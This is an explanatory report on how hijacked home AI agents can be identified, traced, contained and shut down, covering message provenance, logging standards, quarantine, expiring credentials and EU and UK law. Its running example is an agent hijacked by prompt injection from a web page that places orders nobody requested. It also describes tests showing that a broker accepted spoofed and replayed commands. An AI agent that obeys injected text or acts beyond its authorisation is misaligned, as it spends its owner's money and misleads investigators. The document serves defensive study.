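The three-agent home testbed shows that unsigned records can mislead. Zhan and colleagues checked 100 commands that the agents had sent in normal operation, and all of them carried complete provenance, including the sender, the time, the action and a code for linking related messages. They then sent commands with no sender, commands with a false sender, copies of earlier messages, and commands that went straight to a safety-critical channel. The broker, the program that passes messages between the agents,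 accepted all four kinds.

The complete records therefore showed that the agents were cooperating, but did not show that the system could identify an agent that wasn't. People could follow a copy of the agents' messages on Telegram, but a rogue program could bypass that copy by writing directly to an agent's inbox.

Zhan and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own signing key, having the broker check every signature, rejecting repeated messages, and limiting the channels each agent can use. These are established techniques, but the researchers found none of them in the open-source agent software they used. They didn't test how well the techniques would work in the home.

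Weak identification can be worse than none if people rely on it. A hijacked agent could send its orders under the name of the parents' phone assistant, and the grocery service would block the assistant instead of the hijacked agent. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the expertise to show that an ID system is at fault. Investigators therefore shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive.

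### Records that explain what happened

Once the grocery service knows which agent sent the orders, somebody has to find out why it sent them. The service has a record of the orders, but the web page that caused them appears only in the text that the board sent to its model provider. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al.) similarly says that the deployer's logs are better for explaining an agent's behaviour, while a service's logs are better for showing its effects.

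Either record may be missing by the time an investigator looks for it. Some model providers offer a service without logs to protect customers' privacy. In early 2024, Google's version kept records for only 72 hours.

The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft proposal, describes records that would let an investigator trace an action back to the user's original request, including each point where one party gave another permission to act. In the rented house, these records would show that the teenager had authorised the ordering tool but had not asked for the orders. Standards work is at an early stage. Kühlewind asked for an IETF session on tracing agents across services in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). The IETF declined in July 2026, though Flanagan reports that a session with the same name took place at a later meeting.

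NIST, the US standards agency, holds that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to whoever operates them. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a NIST project to demonstrate this with existing standards and asked the public basic questions, including how to issue, update and cancel an agent's keys. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses and that the project was still at the planning stage in November.

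The project will begin with agents inside companies and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The teenager's board is such an agent to the grocery service. Even large institutions still have much to do to identify their own agents. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the official Doug Cossa acknowledges that the US government has no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies.

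### Who can stop it

Several people and companies could stop the orders, but each would also stop different things.

| Who acts | What they can do | What else may stop | How the agent might continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | Unplug the board | Nothing else | The scheduled job resumes when somebody plugs it in |
| The device maker | Send an update or disable the product | Every copy that receives the update | A home-built agent has no maker to do this |
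| The internet provider | Block the house's connection | Other agents in the house | The board connects through a phone |
| The model provider | Cancel the owner's access key | Other agents that use the key | The owner changes provider, or saved scripts run without a model |
| The grocery service | Refuse the orders | Other agents at the same address, if it can't tell them apart | The agent orders from another shop |

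The owner has the most precise control but may be the last to learn of a problem. The teenager may be asleep, and the parents may not know which of the boards on the desk is the agent. By contrast, a manufacturer with a fleet, such as the heat pump maker, can identify a fault in thousands of homes and repair it without the owners' help, as long as the company still exists and the pumps still accept its updates.

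A model provider can respond quickly and has the text that shows what the agent was trying to do. But it may not know what cancelling an API key will do. The same key might serve the board that orders food and another that monitors a freezer. Cancelling the key also may not stop the orders if the board has saved the ordering steps as a script.

No one in the table can do the whole job alone. The grocery service can protect itself immediately, and the owner or model provider can deal with the agent if the service can reach them.

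### Listing a device's connections in advance

A network can limit the damage a device can do by restricting its connections in advance. RFC 8520, an internet standard from 2019, lets a manufacturer publish a file, called a manufacturer usage description, that lists the connections its device needs. When somebody installs the device, it sends the network the file's web address. The network downloads the file and blocks any connection not on the list.

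A smart lamp might need to contact only its maker's server and the home hub. If malware like Mirai took over the lamp, the network would block its attempts to find other devices to infect. The file can also state whether the manufacturer still supports the product, so a network could move unsupported devices into a more restricted group.

The method depends on the manufacturer writing an accurate file and the router being able to enforce it. It limits where a device connects but not how often. An accurate file for the Netgear routers that flooded the University of Wisconsin's time server with requests in 2003 would have listed that server, so the network would have allowed the flood.

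The standard is a poor fit for general-purpose agents. According to its text, general-purpose computers gain little from it because their makers can't predict what they will connect to. Nor can the maker of an agent that browses the web, since the agent's next task may take it to a site nobody had thought of, and a list that allowed every website would restrict very little.

A board like MimiClaw has the opposite problem. Its list could be quite short: a chat service, a model provider and a search service. But almost everything that matters about the agent, including the prompt injection, passes through those three connections, so two boards with identical lists could be doing completely different things. To use the new tool, the teenager would also have to add the grocery service to the list, and the orders would then go to a permitted address.

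Limits on actions would be more useful here than limits on connections. The grocery service could refuse more than one order a day from the agent, or any order above a certain price. It could enforce these limits whatever the board's software does, although every service would need its own.

### Quarantine by the internet provider

If nobody else acts, an internet provider can disconnect the household until the customer deals with the problem. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, through an observational study and a randomised trial covering 220 customers of a medium-sized provider with Mirai infections.

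An internet provider quarantined some customers with infected devices in a "walled garden", which cut off most of the internet and showed them a page explaining how to clean their devices. It sent others only an email, and it didn't notify a control group. Quarantine cleared 92% of infections within 14 days. Email had no observable effect compared with no notice.

In the control group and two comparison networks, where nobody notified the customers, 58% to 74% of infections still went away. So out of 100 infected customers, 26 to 42 would have remained infected without help, compared with 8 after quarantine. By this rough comparison, quarantine removed about 70% to 80% of the infections that would otherwise have persisted.

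Customers didn't need to understand the problem well. Many ran antivirus software on their computers, which does nothing for an infected camera, yet most of the infections went away. Only 5% of customers had another infection in the five months after the first study. In the laboratory, however, vulnerable devices caught Mirai again within minutes, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

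The 92% result is encouraging but may not carry over to language-model agents. A customer who unplugged everything could remove Mirai by accident, but not an infection stored in the notes on the teenager's board. The provider might then reconnect the house between scheduled jobs, while the infection was still present but inactive.

Quarantine would also do more harm in a house that relies on agents. Losing the internet for a day in 2019 might have meant no email or television. In the rented house, it could also cut off the alarm company and stop the heat pump maker from fixing a fault. A provider could leave essential connections open, and usage descriptions could help identify them. But if the infected agent controls the heating, its essential connections are the ones an attacker would want to keep.

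### Devices that nobody maintains

A device can remain a problem long after its maker and owner have stopped thinking about it. Netgear removed the time-server flaw from its products in 2003, after making about 700,000 devices with it. *The Internet of Things Unchecked* (Plonka, 2016) estimates how many of these devices were still contacting the university's server over time. The number rose through 2003 and 2004, as people installed the routers they had bought, and then fell. Some of the devices were still running in 2016, and Plonka describes many thousands of users and networks as burdened by flaws in devices that last more than a decade.

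The number of devices that disappeared varied from year to year, and the share of remaining devices that disappeared wasn't quite constant either, so it is hard to predict from the first few years when the last ones will be gone.

Malware can last for years in the same way. VPNFilter, discovered in 2018, infected routers and storage devices from more than a dozen makers. To get instructions, it first looked on a photo-sharing site for an image in which the attackers had hidden their server's address as map coordinates. If that failed, it tried a second website, and if that failed too, it waited for a specially made packet containing a new address.

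The photo site removed the images, and the FBI took control of the second website with help from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit security group. More than 14,000 infected networks contacted the website in the first two months. After more than two years, 5,447 still did, or about 39%, according to the security company Trend Micro. If the number kept falling at the same rate, it would take over eight more years to drop below 100.

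The FBI had asked owners to restart their devices, but restarting left behind the part of the malware that could wait for a new address. Installing new firmware would have removed it. Many owners couldn't do that, because their internet provider had supplied the router and they had no password for it. Others would have had to find the right file on the maker's website, if the maker had published one, and install it by hand.

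Shadowserver sent the special packet to the remaining networks, and devices on 363 of them connected back. Anyone who understood the malware could have taken those over. Trend Micro's researchers therefore made an image that the seized website could supply, containing the address of Shadowserver's server. A device that received the image would keep contacting that harmless server instead of waiting for a new controller. This leaves the infection in place but makes it much harder for another attacker to use, and the owner doesn't have to do anything. However, Shadowserver has to keep the server running for as long as the devices last.

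### Permissions that expire

If an agent's permissions expire unless somebody renews them, its access ends even when nobody has noticed a problem and cancelled it. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity, because existing systems were designed for long-lived accounts that belong to people.

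For example, the landlord's agent could have permission to change the heating only until the tenancy ends. Even if the landlord forgot about the agent, it would lose access before the next tenants moved in.

Choosing a credential's lifetime involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent renews its credential when half of that lifetime is left, and a thief steals the credential at a random moment.

| | Lasts 24 hours | Lasts 1 hour |
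|---|---|---|
| Average time the thief can use it | 18 hours | 45 minutes |
| Renewals a second for a million agents | 23 | 556 |
| Longest renewal outage every agent survives | 12 hours | 30 minutes |

The one-hour credential gives better protection against theft, but it makes the agents depend heavily on the renewal service. If that service failed for as long as many metastable failures last, the credentials of a million agents would expire. Renewals would also need random delays, as retries do, so that the agents didn't overload the service when it recovered.

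A designer can set permission to unlock the front door or spend money to expire after a few minutes, and let permission to keep the house at 18°C last for months.

When an agent's credentials expire, it loses its authority but can still send traffic. The Netgear routers needed no permission to request the time, so expiring credentials wouldn't have slowed their requests. A board with expired credentials can likewise keep sending orders to the grocery service, which still has to receive them even though rejecting them takes little computation.

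If a heat pump's manufacturer goes out of business and nobody else can renew its agent's permissions, a working pump might stop. A safer design would let the pump keep running as an ordinary thermostat-controlled heater, without remote control, after its agent's credentials expire.

### Shutting an agent down without causing more harm

A forced shutdown can do more damage than the fault it is meant to fix. Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that stopping an agent that others depend on may cause cascading failures. If the heat pump maker disabled a faulty agent in every home on a January night, the houses would get cold, and owners might all turn on electric heaters at once.

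Operators can reduce this risk by removing an agent's most dangerous permissions before switching it off. The heat pump's agent might lose access to the internet but keep following a fixed heating schedule. The manufacturer could then replace the agent in one small group of homes at a time, as with a staged software update.

The teenager's board can go off immediately, because nobody depends on it. But unplugging it only pauses the problem. To retire it properly, the teenager would need to:

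- cancel its keys for the model, the chat service and the grocery service;
- delete the scheduled job and any notes that the prompt injection left behind;
- check whether it started helper agents or passed the instruction to other agents in the house;
- reinstall the software before using the board again.

The grocery service would also have to cancel the orders, which is easy if it has kept them separate and hasn't yet sent any food. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recommends that the systems agents use have built-in ways to reverse an agent's actions. Placing an order or changing a database may be reversible, but unlocking a door usually isn't.

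The power to shut down agents needs the same protection as software updates, because anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key could turn off a whole city's heat pumps.

### What the law requires

The law puts most of the responsibility on manufacturers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers connected hardware and software that companies supply in the EU. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. These reporting duties also cover products already on the market.

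Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must also tell buyers when the updates will end. This should reduce the number of products that manufacturers abandon soon after selling them. But a router that runs for 13 years, as some of Netgear's did, could still go eight years without updates.

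The UK's product security rules, in force since April 2024, are narrower. Makers of connected consumer products can't use one default password for every unit, which deals with the main weakness that Mirai exploited. They must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state the minimum time they will provide updates. The rules don't set a minimum length, so a manufacturer can comply by announcing a short period.

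Gardhouse and colleagues find that most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. High-risk systems include certain safety components of regulated products, and systems for listed uses in areas such as education and the administration of justice. An agent used as a safety component in running the electricity supply could qualify, but one that makes a heat pump more efficient probably wouldn't.

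For high-risk systems, the Act requires automatic logs and a way for people to intervene or stop the system safely. These address two of the main difficulties in dealing with a misbehaving agent. The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Separately, the Act can require that people know they are dealing with an AI system, but as Chan and colleagues point out, they may still not know which system it is.

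A home-made agent falls largely outside these laws.

| Law | A product that a company sells with an agent | The teenager's home-built agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer must report exploited flaws and, from December 2027, provide updates | No duties for the teenager, who isn't supplying a product commercially; the chip's maker is responsible for the chip |
| UK product security rules | The manufacturer must meet the password, contact and update rules | No duties unless somebody supplies it as a product |
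| EU AI Act | Duties depend mainly on whether the agent is high-risk | Personal use is exempt from the duties on users; the company behind the model has its own duties |

If the teenager started selling the boards, the product rules could apply, and the teenager would count as the manufacturer. Publishing the code for free generally wouldn't trigger those rules, because the Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software shared outside a commercial activity. Thousands of people could therefore build the same flawed agent, and neither they nor the programmer who wrote it would have a duty to provide updates.

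Other laws still apply, including those against breaking into computers, and somebody who suffers a loss may be able to sue, but these mostly help after the harm is done. While the board is sending its orders, the most practical powers come from contracts. The internet provider and the model provider can usually suspend a customer who disrupts other services, but they generally have no duty to find the faulty agent or help the family repair it.
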